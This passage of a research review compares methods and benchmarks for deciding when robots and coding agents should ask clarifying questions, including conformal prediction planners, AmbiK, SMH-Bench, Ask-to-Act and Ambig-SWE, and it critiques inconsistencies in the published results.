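The team ran the methods on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on two small open models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3. All four are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what a robot with a new model would do.

Of the 14 combinations of a conformal method with a model, seven never asked for help and one asked practically every time. The rest fell in between, but their help rates hardly depended on the type of task, as these examples show:

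| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AmbiK calls for | Never | Always | Rarely | Rarely |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama 3 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

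With GPT-4, LofreeCP asked questions slightly less often on tasks that depended on the user's preferences than on clear tasks. No method reached 20% on set overlap, and most scores were at or near zero, so even when a robot asked, it was seldom choosing among the right options.

In Ivanova and colleagues' table, LofreeCP scored up to 44% on pair differentiation, KnowNo and LAP each scored up to 40%, and the plain prompt scored up to 17%. Seven of the ten results for KnowNo and LAP were above 10%, which contradicts the paper's statement that no method except LofreeCP reached 10%.

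These higher figures are still unimpressive. If the sizes of both sets were random numbers from one to four, the ambiguous task would have the larger set in 37.5% of pairs. The measure also conflicts with AmbiK's rules. A robot that followed the rules perfectly would ask only about preferences and treat both tasks in every other pair alike, so it would score 42%. LofreeCP scored 44% with Llama 3, but with that model it asked questions on three quarters of the clear tasks.

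Some of the published figures contradict each other. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 has a reported help rate of zero but a pair differentiation of 27%. To pass a pair, the robot needs at least two options for the ambiguous task, which counts as asking for help, so a help rate of zero should mean a pair differentiation of zero.

The plain prompt often beat the conformal methods on intent coverage, although with Llama 2, LofreeCP was ahead on all three ambiguous types. With GPT-4, the plain prompt's single action contained 69% of the keywords for clear tasks and 33% for preference tasks, compared with 9% and 2% for KnowNo's sets. This suggests that the model wrote more suitable actions under the plain prompt, but not that it noticed ambiguity. On pair differentiation, the plain prompt did worse than KnowNo in four of five model set-ups.

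The no-help robot scored zero on intent coverage throughout, which Ivanova and colleagues take as evidence that acting on the model's first choice works worst. But they used the same prompt to write the action in the no-help and plain-prompt conditions, so the zeros probably come from the scoring.

### Why KnowNo did better on its own tasks

To check their version of KnowNo, the team ran it with GPT-3.5 on the 300 office-kitchen tasks of Ren and colleagues. It succeeded in 79% of them and asked for help in 80% (or 85%, according to a table in the same paper), close to what Ren and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. But Ivanova and colleagues count only 170 of the 300 tasks (57%) as ambiguous, so KnowNo asked for help needlessly in at least 23% of the tasks.

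The greater length of AmbiK's tasks is unlikely to explain the poor results there. AmbiK plans average about seven steps, while the office-kitchen tasks have one. But when the team removed the earlier steps from the prompt and left only the ambiguous one, KnowNo's intent coverage fell slightly, for example from 6% to 2% on preference tasks. AmbiK's kitchens are also more crowded, with about 23 objects instead of three or four, and the team didn't test the effect of that separately.

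The pairs are hard by design, because taking "ceramic" out of an instruction changes what the robot should do but barely changes the model's input text. The office-kitchen tasks don't come in such pairs, so a method could do well on them even if it doesn't respond to the removal of one word.

Overconfidence probably matters too. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the GPT models gave nearly all their confidence to one option, so only that option stayed in the set. Conformal prediction should compensate by making the threshold more lenient, and the threshold did become very lenient. For KnowNo with either GPT model, the calibrated value q was 1.00 after rounding, so the minimum confidence for an option to stay was below 1%. The robot still never asked for help, according to the reported help rates.

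The team's adaptation may also have weakened the method. The prompts for AmbiK leave out KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the model's four suggestions are all wrong, no threshold can put a correct option in the set. LAP's result on the office-kitchen tasks is another reason for doubt. It succeeded in only 17% of them, against a target of 80%, although Mullen and Manocha, using GPT-4, had found it better than KnowNo on tasks from the same source.

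### Answers in the conversation

AmbiK leaves out earlier conversation, which can often supply what an instruction lacks. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tests whether planners use this context. In one simulated household task, a user talks about making a baked potato and later tells the robot to put "a heated one" in the sink, which a person would understand to mean the potato.

The 2,700 instructions cover nine difficulty levels, which combine three degrees of vagueness with three kinds of conversation. The user may name the object throughout, refer to it vaguely only in the instruction, or name it once and refer to it vaguely after that. The conversation may be complete, contain misleading names (such as a Mrs Rose in a home with a rose), or contain misleading names and lack details.

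A planner using Llama 3.1, a small open model, succeeded in 58% of tasks when given only a clear instruction and in 47% when the conversation was included. Its success rate fell to 30% with a vague instruction, and to 22% when references in the conversation were vague too. Across the planners, the drop ranged from 7 to 37 percentage points. Most of the extra failures involved the wrong object. With GPT-4o-mini, for instance, such failures rose from 7% to 46% of tasks as the references became vaguer.

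Jiang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the instruction in clear terms before planning. This raised the Llama planner's success rate from 22% to 29% on the vaguest tasks. The gain was larger, from 47% to 59%, on tasks where the user had named everything explicitly. Deleting the conversation worked nearly as well on those explicit tasks, so rewriting seems to help partly by removing distractions.

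The test used mostly small models because these can run on board a robot, and it measured only whether the robot completed the task. A planner that fails to connect "a heated one" with the potato might ask a needless question if it could, or might confidently pick up a plate.

### Questions that a robot should decline to answer

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied questions about a home rather than instructions. They showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions that these people might ask a robot. About 32% of the questions lacked information needed to answer them.

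The team then wrote 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer, and paired them with 1,636 answerable ones. Two of the five types of unanswerable question resemble the gaps in AmbiK. A question may refer to several objects, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when there are several white cabinets, or it may depend on taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful. The other three types ask about something the robot can't see without moving things, something the video doesn't reveal, or something that doesn't exist.

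Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer 43% of the questions that it should have declined, compared with 22% for GPT-5, 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for people. Gemini declined 86% of the questions when the video lacked the information needed to answer, but only 4% when the question could refer to several objects. People declined 89% of the questions that could refer to several objects.

A robot that doesn't notice an instruction is ambiguous may also waste time looking for an answer. When a simulated robot had to explore a home, ambiguous questions reduced its success at reaching the right place from 77% to 61% and increased the number of camera frames it processed by 43%.

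Telling a model to look out for unanswerable questions mostly made it decline more questions, answerable or not. With one such prompt, a small open model declined 76% of the questions it should have declined, up from 29%. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 57%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

Training raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, but the model had learned which wordings tend to be unanswerable. It would give the same reply whether a room had one white cabinet or three. Its accuracy was still 86% when the team swapped in random images and 87% when they removed the images altogether. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 86%.

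AmbiK is open to a similar shortcut. Both tasks in a pair are set in the same kitchen, so only the wording differs, and the ambiguous version is about five words shorter on average. A model trained on AmbiK might learn to ask for clarification whenever an instruction is short. A test that kept the instruction the same and changed the number of mugs in the kitchen would detect this.

### Newer models in smart homes

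*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests the newest models. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 connected devices, and 150 are ambiguous. For example, a user may complain that "the room is too dark" or ask the oven to heat lunch without saying for how long.

The researchers tested 13 models in two settings. In the direct setting, the model gets a full description of the home and must reply at once in a fixed format. In the interactive setting, it starts with a list of rooms and devices and uses tools to look up the rest. The table gives success rates on the ambiguous tasks in both settings. The last two columns count mistakes about whether to ask. They cover all kinds of tasks, but the researchers reported them only for the direct setting.

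| Model | Direct | Interactive | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 92% | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 85% | 60 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 91% | 14 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 85% | 85 | 26 |

These models don't follow the all-or-nothing pattern seen in AmbiK. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often asked needless questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often acted when it should have asked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made both errors about equally often. In the interactive setting, even the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded in 72% of the ambiguous tasks. Ambiguous tasks were also no longer the hardest for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 64% of the tasks that involved setting up automatic routines.

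Being able to look things up probably explains much of the gain from the direct to the interactive setting, since a model can check which lights are on before deciding what "too dark" calls for. Formatting may explain some of it too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 58 errors in the direct setting from failed requests or replies the software couldn't read.

The instructions to the models also made the decision easier. They told each model to act when it could infer a single target, to ask for clarification when there were several reasonable readings, and not to assume that a request covered the whole home. The results therefore measure how well models apply a stated policy, and a robot without such instructions might do worse.

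### Who decides that a question is needless?

AmbiK's labellers had to imagine a stranger giving them the instruction. They labelled the ambiguity as a preference if they would ask the stranger to clarify, and as common sense or safety otherwise. According to the guidelines, some cases are hard to classify. For example, whether to wash vegetables for a salad could be a matter of safety, common sense or the user's taste.

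One of the guidelines' examples is just as debatable. A user wants chopped cabbage, cucumber and carrot in "a mixing bowl", and the kitchen has a large bowl and a small one. The label is "preference", so the robot must ask which bowl to use. But the guidelines also list the sizes of things as common sense, and many cooks would reach for the large bowl. Another example treats heating water for tea in the kettle as common knowledge, although some people use the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks reflect particular cultural norms. The labellers' 95% agreement shows that three colleagues with shared guidelines could apply the rule consistently, but a household might classify some of the tasks differently.

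People who took the test by Wu and colleagues also disagreed with some of its labels. They declined to answer 99% of the questions whose answers weren't in the video, but only 75% of those that depended on taste, such as whether a painting was beautiful.

A benchmark can still be used to judge the extreme cases. LofreeCP with Llama 2 asked for help with every clear task in AmbiK, and almost anyone would consider those questions needless. For the cases in between, researchers could record how many people would ask for help with each task. A robot that asked about the mixing bowls would then be penalized only slightly if half of those people would have asked too.

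Researchers could also state how much trouble a mistake and a question would each cause the user, and compare the two to decide whether the robot should ask. This would change some of the expected answers. In the instructions for *SMH-Bench*, a user says that the living room is a little hot, and the sample response asks whether to adjust the fan or the air conditioner. But the user can switch off an unwanted fan in seconds, so a robot that made this comparison would probably turn the fan on and tell the user.

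## How have later robots learned to ask fewer needless questions?

KnowNo's kitchen robot asked a needless question in at least about a quarter of its tasks. Later researchers have worked on different causes of such questions. A planner may reason badly about the instruction, be unsure of steps that the user made clear, or lack a camera view of the label that would answer its question. The largest measured drop came from showing the planner worked explanations of similar cases before calibrating it, which cut needless questions from 51% of clear tasks to 6%. A robot that learned by trial and error in simulated homes got much better at fetching the right object, but it still asked more than twice as many questions as necessary.

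### Reasoning before calibrating

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) keeps KnowNo's multiple-choice format and conformal prediction, but has the model reason about the ambiguity first. A person marks the valid options for each of 400 practice tasks. The model writes an explanation of why those options are valid, and the software stores it with the task. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored tasks with the most similar wording and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then lists options for the new task, reasons about which ones fit, and finally gives each option a confidence.

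Suppose a robot has a stored explanation that a metal bowl is dangerous in a microwave, which leaves only the plastic one. The user now says "place the tray in the oven", and there is a metal tray and a plastic tray on the counter. The robot can use the same kind of reasoning to choose the metal tray this time, without asking.

The guarantee still holds because the calibration tasks go through the same steps. If the explanations help, the model assigns higher confidence to the right options in those tasks, so the threshold becomes stricter and fewer wrong options pass.

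Liang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on 200 written kitchen tasks, many of which involved safety, and set a target success rate of 85%. They also tested a version without conformal prediction, in which the model just wrote out the set of valid options. In the table, "success" means that the set contained what the user wanted.

| Method | Success | Help rate | Asked, out of clear tasks | Wrong, out of tasks where it didn't ask | Set exactly right |
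|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Plain prompt, uncalibrated | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, uncalibrated | 87.5% | 67.0% | 10.3% | 30.8% | 79.0% |
| Worked explanations, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Worked explanations, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

With the plain prompt, the robot also asked few needless questions, but when it acted without asking, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Telling the model to reason step by step, without worked explanations, made needless questions more common. The human labels behind the explanations also matter. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Liang and colleagues got a 66% success rate when they retrieved explanations the model had written without seeing the right answers, compared with 91% for the uncalibrated version of their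 own method.

The questions also improved. In a separate test on safety-critical tasks, 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option, so the robot might have offered to do something dangerous. The uncalibrated version of the new method included an unsafe option in 6% of its sets.

The uncalibrated version did best, which is awkward for conformal prediction. Liang and colleagues present this as a trade-off, since only the calibrated version guarantees a success rate. But the guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and under the same assumption, 193 successes in 200 test tasks are already strong evidence of a true rate above 90%. Calibration adds a way to set the rate in advance, but here it greatly reduced precision.

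One of the published figures must be wrong. The percentages for needless questions imply that at least 78 of the 200 tasks were clear. A robot that never asked about those could have a help rate of at most 61%, but the table reports 67.5%. The error is too small to change the comparison with KnowNo.

The method needs no training, and 100 to 200 stored explanations worked about as well as 400. In one test, it roughly doubled the cost of using GPT-4, from $4.80 to $9.80. Liang and colleagues ran everything as text on a laptop, without a robot.

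### Unclear requests and unfamiliar tasks

A robot may be unsure because the request is unclear or because it has never dealt with anything similar. Asking the user helps with the first problem but often not the second. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell different sources of uncertainty apart.

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate them separately. Their system, CURE, works out how likely the request is to be ambiguous (A), how unfamiliar the task is (D) and how likely the plan is to succeed (p). A small neural network, trained on past tasks, estimates A and p from the language model's internal activity. To measure unfamiliarity, the team fixes one network at random and trains a second to copy its output on known tasks. The copy is good for tasks like those and poor for others,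 so the gap between the two outputs serves as D. With the weights that the team chose, the overall score is

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − 0.6A)p + 30D.

For a familiar task with a 90% chance of success, the uncertainty is 0.10 if the request is clear and 0.64 if it is ambiguous. But a perfectly clear request also scores 0.64 if D is 0.018. The system separates the two problems and then combines them into one score, so a robot can't determine from that score alone whether a question would help.

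The score ranks tasks well. Yin and colleagues measured how the success rate changed as the robot got help with more of its tasks, and higher scores are better. In kitchen tasks, the two full versions of CURE scored 0.534 and 0.547, compared with 0.395 for KnowNo. On a simulated table with blocks and bowls, CURE scored 0.732 and KnowNo 0.351. The test left out KnowNo's conformal step, so it compared measures of confidence rather than complete methods.

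Most of the gain seems to come from checking for ambiguity. Asking a language model whether the request was ambiguous, and combining the answer with KnowNo's confidence, raised the kitchen score from 0.395 to 0.501. Adding a measure of unfamiliarity to CURE raised its score only from 0.483 to 0.534. CURE also needs new training for each set of tasks, and its scores aren't calibrated to success rates, so it can't guarantee a particular success rate.

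*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes a robot that does respond differently to the two problems. A motion policy proposes ten ways to move the arm, a learned simulation predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. Conformal prediction then narrows down a list of options made up of the distinct results and "none of the above". As in KnowNo, the robot acts if one result remains and asks the user if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot can't do the task yet, so it asks a person to guide its arm, which gives it new training data.

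Here too, the model reasons before calibration. It lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and judges how well each motion's result would fit each possibility. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten motions lead to the right-hand hole. If the model judges the motions directly, it tends to pick the right-hand hole very confidently. If it first estimates, say, a 15% chance that the user is left-handed, it gives "none of the above" about 15% of its confidence, and the robot may ask.

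Ordinary step-by-step reasoning also did badly in this test, with the robot asking for clarification nearly 100% of the time in some set-ups. Listing the user's possible intentions met the target of keeping the right options in the set at least 85% of the time, with fewer questions. On a real arm, asking for clarification raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the same kind of system without calibration. People had to step in for 6% of the steps in a cup-sorting task, compared with 10% and 16% for two earlier methods of learning from corrections. However, the team calibrated on only 80 cases, so a robot with an 85% target could easily keep the right options in the set as little as about 77% of the time or as much as 92%.

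### Training for small prediction sets

The team behind *CoFineLLM* changed the model itself. A conventionally trained model learns to give the right answer a high probability, but nothing in its training discourages a wrong answer from scoring just high enough to enter the prediction set. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for that. For each practice step, the training minimises

loss = −log(p) + λ · max(0, r − δ),

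where p is the model's confidence in the right action, r is its confidence in the strongest rival, and δ is the minimum confidence for entering the set. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main test. The second term applies only if the right action is already in the set, that is, if p is at least δ.

Suppose the minimum confidence, δ, is 0.20, the right action has a confidence of 0.55 and the strongest alternative has 0.35. The alternative exceeds the minimum by 0.15, so training lowers its confidence. If the right action had only 0.10, the penalty would be off, and the model would learn only to raise that confidence. Training shrinks the set only once it contains the right action, because shrinking it earlier would teach the model nothing useful. The researchers also tried an earlier loss function, designed for image classifiers, that penalises large sets from the start. With that function, the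 model never learned anything and needed help at every step.

The value of δ depends on the model, which changes during training, so the software periodically recalculates δ from 400 calibration missions. It also replaces the on-off condition with a gradual one so that training can adjust the model smoothly.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world. A typical mission was "put the yellow ball next to the red key", and at each step the model chose among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. The table shows help rates as a share of steps.

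| Target for correct plans | Conventional fine-tuning | CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model needed help at every step, so most of the reduction in help came from conventional training. The extra penalty helped least at the strictest target. With a 95% target, CoFineLLM completed 50% of missions without any help, up from 41%.

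The guarantee still holds after fine-tuning because developers calibrate the finished model in the usual way. In the main test, the plan was correct in 98.7% of missions, above the 95% target. However, the paper allows developers to reuse the calibration missions from training for the final calibration, even though the model has by then adapted to the threshold those missions produced. Calibrating on a fresh set of missions would keep the proof valid.

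CoFineLLM still planned 98.1% of missions correctly in a smaller grid with cones, fire hydrants and cars, where the guarantee no longer applied. Its help rate was 6.0%, compared with 11.7% after conventional fine-tuning. The team also demonstrated some of these plans on a small wheeled robot.

None of these missions was underspecified. The user had said exactly which ball to put next to which key, so every question, such as whether to turn left, came from the model's own weakness. CoFineLLM makes such questions rarer, but it is unclear whether the model would still ask the questions that matter. When a request fits two cups equally well, the user could mean either one, and a penalty on alternatives could teach the model to ignore one of them.

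### Learning by trial and error

The methods so far assume that the planner has a description of the scene. In a real home, a robot may have to search several rooms before it knows that there are four cups. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ask-to-Act, a task built around this problem. A user says "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" but has one particular cup in mind. The robot sees only what its camera shows, and it can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

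The team trained a small vision-language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from a numerical reward. A reward for success alone would come too rarely to teach anything, so they also rewarded progress along the way. Before training, the language model Llama 3 received a written description of each simulated home, including which object the user wanted. It listed the subgoals, such as picking up the right cup, and every good sequence of questions. During training, the software gave

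- 10 points for completing the task,
- 2.5 points for reaching a subgoal,
- up to 1 point in total for useful questions,
- −0.05 points for each question beyond the minimum needed, and
- −0.01 points for every step.

If four cups are on one table and the user has said that the red one is wrong, the robot earns a reward for asking "Is it the blue cup?" but not for asking "Is it on the table?" Llama 3 produced its lists in advance, so it didn't have to run during the 50 million training steps.

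The next table compares the trained robot with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with other versions of the same small model. The "new tasks" were also harder, requiring more questions than any training task. The last column gives the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed, for familiar kinds of task in new homes.

| Method | Information about the home | Success, new homes | Success, new tasks | Questions ÷ minimum |
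|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | Complete written list | 56% | 47% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | Complete written list | 96% | 95% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | Written list of what it had found | 62% | 49% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Camera | 25% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Small model, trained on example runs | Camera | 48% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera | 90% | 65% | 2.6 |
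| The same, unable to ask | Camera | 34% | 22% | 0 |

Without asking questions, the robot did no better than a program that picked one of the matching objects at random and delivered it without error. That program succeeded in 37% of the familiar tasks and 24% of the new ones. The robot also needed the reward for useful questions. With only the subgoal rewards, it asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary and still succeeded only 35% of the time. With only a reward for success, it never completed a task.

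GPT-4o with a few examples did best when it had a complete list of the home's contents, so the main difficulty was finding the objects, not working out what to ask. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do much better from camera images alone.

The rewards used in training may help explain why the robot asked 2.6 questions for every necessary one. Each extra question lowered its score by 0.06 points, counting the step it took, while success added 10. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, an extra question was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The robot may therefore have been asking about as often as its training encouraged. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions that could ask up to four extra questions without a penalty, and these succeeded more often. A developer whose users dislike interruptions could instead raise the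 penalty, but the robot would then succeed less often.

The yes-or-no format also inflates the number of questions. With four cups of different colours, the robot may need three yes-or-no questions, while "What colour is it?" would need only one. The team used this format so that software could check every question and answer, and names open-ended dialogue as future work.

### From dialogue to arm movements

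The robot in *Ask-to-Act* chose from 116 ready-made skills, such as "pick up the apple", that the simulator carried out. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connected a questioning model to a real robot arm. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters marks each request as ambiguous or clear, asks questions until it can restate the request precisely, and then signals whether the robot should act or refuse. A second model turns the restated request and the camera images into movements.

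The team first trains the dialogue model on 1,150 conversations about photographs of the robot's workspace. A larger model wrote these conversations, and people checked them. The team then freezes the dialogue model and trains the rest of the system on 410 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. When the team let even part of the dialogue model change during this second stage, the model lost its ability to resolve ambiguity, and the robot failed every task.

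Lin and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of 11 tasks, such as pouring water from the red cup when the user had said only "the cup". Their robot succeeded in 82.7% of trials. A leading robot model without dialogue succeeded in 79.1% when it was given the precise request from the start, and the same model succeeded in 78.2% when a 72-billion-parameter planner asked the questions. The three systems did about equally well, since the gaps were only eight and ten trials out of 220, but Lin and colleagues' robot used a far smaller planner. A version limited to a few fixed skills, as in Ask-to-Act, succeeded in only 8.6% of trials, largely because small errors in locating objects ruined the movements.

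The test shows that a robot can ask and then act with little loss in performance, but it provides almost no evidence about needless questions. Every request in the main comparison was ambiguous, and so was the opening request in every training conversation, so a robot that always asked would have done just as well. Lin and colleagues report that the success rate was nearly the same for precise requests, but they don't report whether the robot asked about those requests anyway.

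### Looking before asking

A robot can sometimes find the missing information by looking around instead of asking. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish between details the robot hasn't seen and details the user hasn't given. If a user asks for the box marked "A" and the letter is out of view, the robot can move its camera. If the user asks for some medicine and there are three kinds on the table, looking won't reveal which one the user wants.

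Liu and Yang's robot has a camera on its arm. After each image, a vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, decides whether to look from another angle, ask the user or choose an object. They compared this method with three others that used only the first image. One guessed without asking, one suggested a single object at a time, and one asked the user to choose among descriptions of the objects. They ran each method once on each of nine scenes.

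| Method | Right object | Questions, total |
|---|---|---|
| Move the camera, ask if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| Suggest one object at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Ask the user to choose | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Guess | 2 of 9 | 0 |

In five scenes, the answer was printed on an object in front of the robot but was hidden or hard to read. The moving robot found all five answers without asking, while the two questioning methods each asked one question per scene. In two more scenes, the box the user wanted was outside the first image. Only the moving robot found it, because no question about the visible boxes could lead to the right one.

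In the remaining two scenes, the robot had to ask which medicine the user wanted, even after moving the camera. But moving the camera let it read the packages and offer the medicines by name. The method that suggested one object at a time instead asked whether the user meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". When the user replied with the name of the medicine, the robot repeated the question word for word.

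A question's usefulness depends on how much the answer would reveal and whether the user can give it. Suppose a robot must find the right mug among eight, four red and four blue, each with a different serial number underneath. The serial number would identify the mug at once, but hardly anyone knows it, so the robot should ask about colour first. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) presents a method that considers both factors, because a question that is hard to answer may lead to a wrong or uncertain reply and then more questions.

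Looking can also be less efficient than asking. In one scene, the robot took 16 extra views to tell two volumes of a book apart, when a single question would have been enough. The other evidence scenes took no more than three. Users may prefer the 16 views if they are in another room and the question if they are standing beside the robot. The robot has no explicit rule for weighing extra views against a question, and one attempt per scene is too few to show how reliably it stops looking when only the user knows the answer.

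### What each method needs

| Method | What developers must supply | Guarantee | Tests on a real robot | A person answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective planning | 400 explained tasks (fewer may do), 400 calibration tasks | If calibrated | None | No |
| CURE | Labelled tasks and new training for each set of tasks | No | None | No |
| *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | 80 calibration cases, demonstrations for the arm | Yes | Two tasks | Not stated |
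| CoFineLLM | 4,000 training missions, 400 calibration missions | Yes | Demonstration only | No |
| Ask-to-Act | A simulator that knows every object's place, 50 million training steps | No | None | No |
| Ask-to-Clarify | 1,150 conversations, 410 demonstrations | No | 11 tasks | Not stated |
| Active perception | A movable camera, no training | No | Nine scenes | Yes |

These methods can't be ranked by their headline figures, which measure different things. A "help rate" may count tasks or steps, while Ask-to-Act compares the number of questions with a minimum. Measuring needless questions directly requires reporting how often the robot asks when the request is clear. Of the work compared here, only *Introspective Planning* and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* report this.

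A developer who can't train a model could start with stored explanations and a movable camera. They might work well together because they address different causes of needless questions, but a guarantee for the combination would need calibration cases that include the camera movements.

Real users would test these systems in ways that stored answers can't. In one of the medicine scenes, Liu and Yang's robot named all three boxes and asked which one the user needed. The user asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems, which arguably described two of the boxes, the probiotic tablets and the digestive tablets. The robot chose a box without asking again, and the trial counted as a success because Liu and Yang had defined the target by the user's answer.

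## Do coding agents ask when requirements have been withheld?

Coding agents seldom ask about missing requirements unless their instructions encourage them to. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from real software issues, six models almost never asked about the gaps unprompted, although every model solved more issues when it was required to ask. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, and the agents asked in about 14% of the runs with an ambiguous or incomplete instruction.

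### What the shortened issues leave out

The 500 issues in Ambig-SWE come from 12 Python projects. One shortened issue describes a method that fails when given bytes, although a similar method accepts both text and bytes. The shortened issue doesn't name the method, so a programmer would have to search the project for two methods that differ in this way. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was and what input made it fail. The simulated user, who had the original issue, replied that the method was Header.fromstring.

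Other summaries reveal more. One names the faulty component, InheritDocstrings, and explains that it mishandles properties because it checks only for functions. A competent programmer could search the code for that name and probably fix the fault without asking anything, so this issue is hardly underspecified by the expert test.

On average, a summary contained 18% of the words in the original issue and 9% of its named items. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that reviewers had marked as underspecified, and found that the real ones usually had more code snippets, error messages, links and instructions for reproducing the fault. Some real issues contain just as little detail, such as one that consists only of a request for plain-text printing of "Singularity Functions". But most of the summaries left out more than a typical user would. The team didn't use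 naturally vague issues because these have no complete version to compare with.

### How much compulsory questions helped

Each model worked in three settings: with the full issue, with the shortened issue and no one to ask, and with the shortened issue and the simulated user. In the last setting, the prompt said that the user had hidden details and told the agent to ask for them in at most three exchanges. The simulated user could also draw on the developers' discussion of the issue and a list of the files to change.

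All six models solved more issues when they asked questions than when they couldn't, but fewer than when they had the full issue. The largest improvement was 74%, which must be a relative gain because no model solved more than about two thirds of the issues after asking. A hypothetical rise from 23% to 40% of issues solved, for example, would be a 74% relative gain.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues with answers to its questions as it did with the full text. The figure was up to 80% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. These percentages don't measure how much of the drop in performance the questions reversed. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the issues with the full text, 30% with the short text, and 48% with the short text and answers to its questions. It solves 80% as many issues as it did with the full text,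 but the answers make up only 60% of the difference between the short and full texts.

The absolute solve rates for the two newest models are uncertain. The paper's text reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.8% of the issues after asking and Qwen 3 Coder solved 46%, but one of its tables implies about 62% and 55%. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the text and the table agree on about 40%. Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 solved only about 7% and 5% of the issues even with answers, so they may have lacked the skill to use what they learned.

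Asking questions didn't reduce the agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 65 steps per issue without questions and 75 with them. Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way. Even when the user told it which files to change, it tended to search the code for them.

The cooperative simulated user makes asking look better than it is, but memorisation may make it look worse. The issues and their fixes are public on GitHub, so a model may have seen them in training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest this leakage as a possible reason why some models did well on the shortened issues without asking. In one issue about how to interpret two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled several published standards and correctly assumed that a cutoff value of 70 in the code was the problem. A model that remembers the fix, or the standard behind it, gains little from asking, but it would have no such memory of a company's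 private code.

### Choosing when to ask

In a second experiment, agents could ask questions but didn't have to. Each agent randomly received either the full issue or the shortened one, and the team recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They tried three prompts. In the neutral one, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate one, they told it to check carefully for missing information before starting. In the strong one, they told it that its success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities mattered.

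The first figure in each cell below is the share of correct decisions about whether to ask. The figures in brackets are the share of full issues where the agent asked a needless question, followed by the share of shortened issues where it failed to ask. An agent that always asked, or never asked, would be correct half the time.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
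| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |

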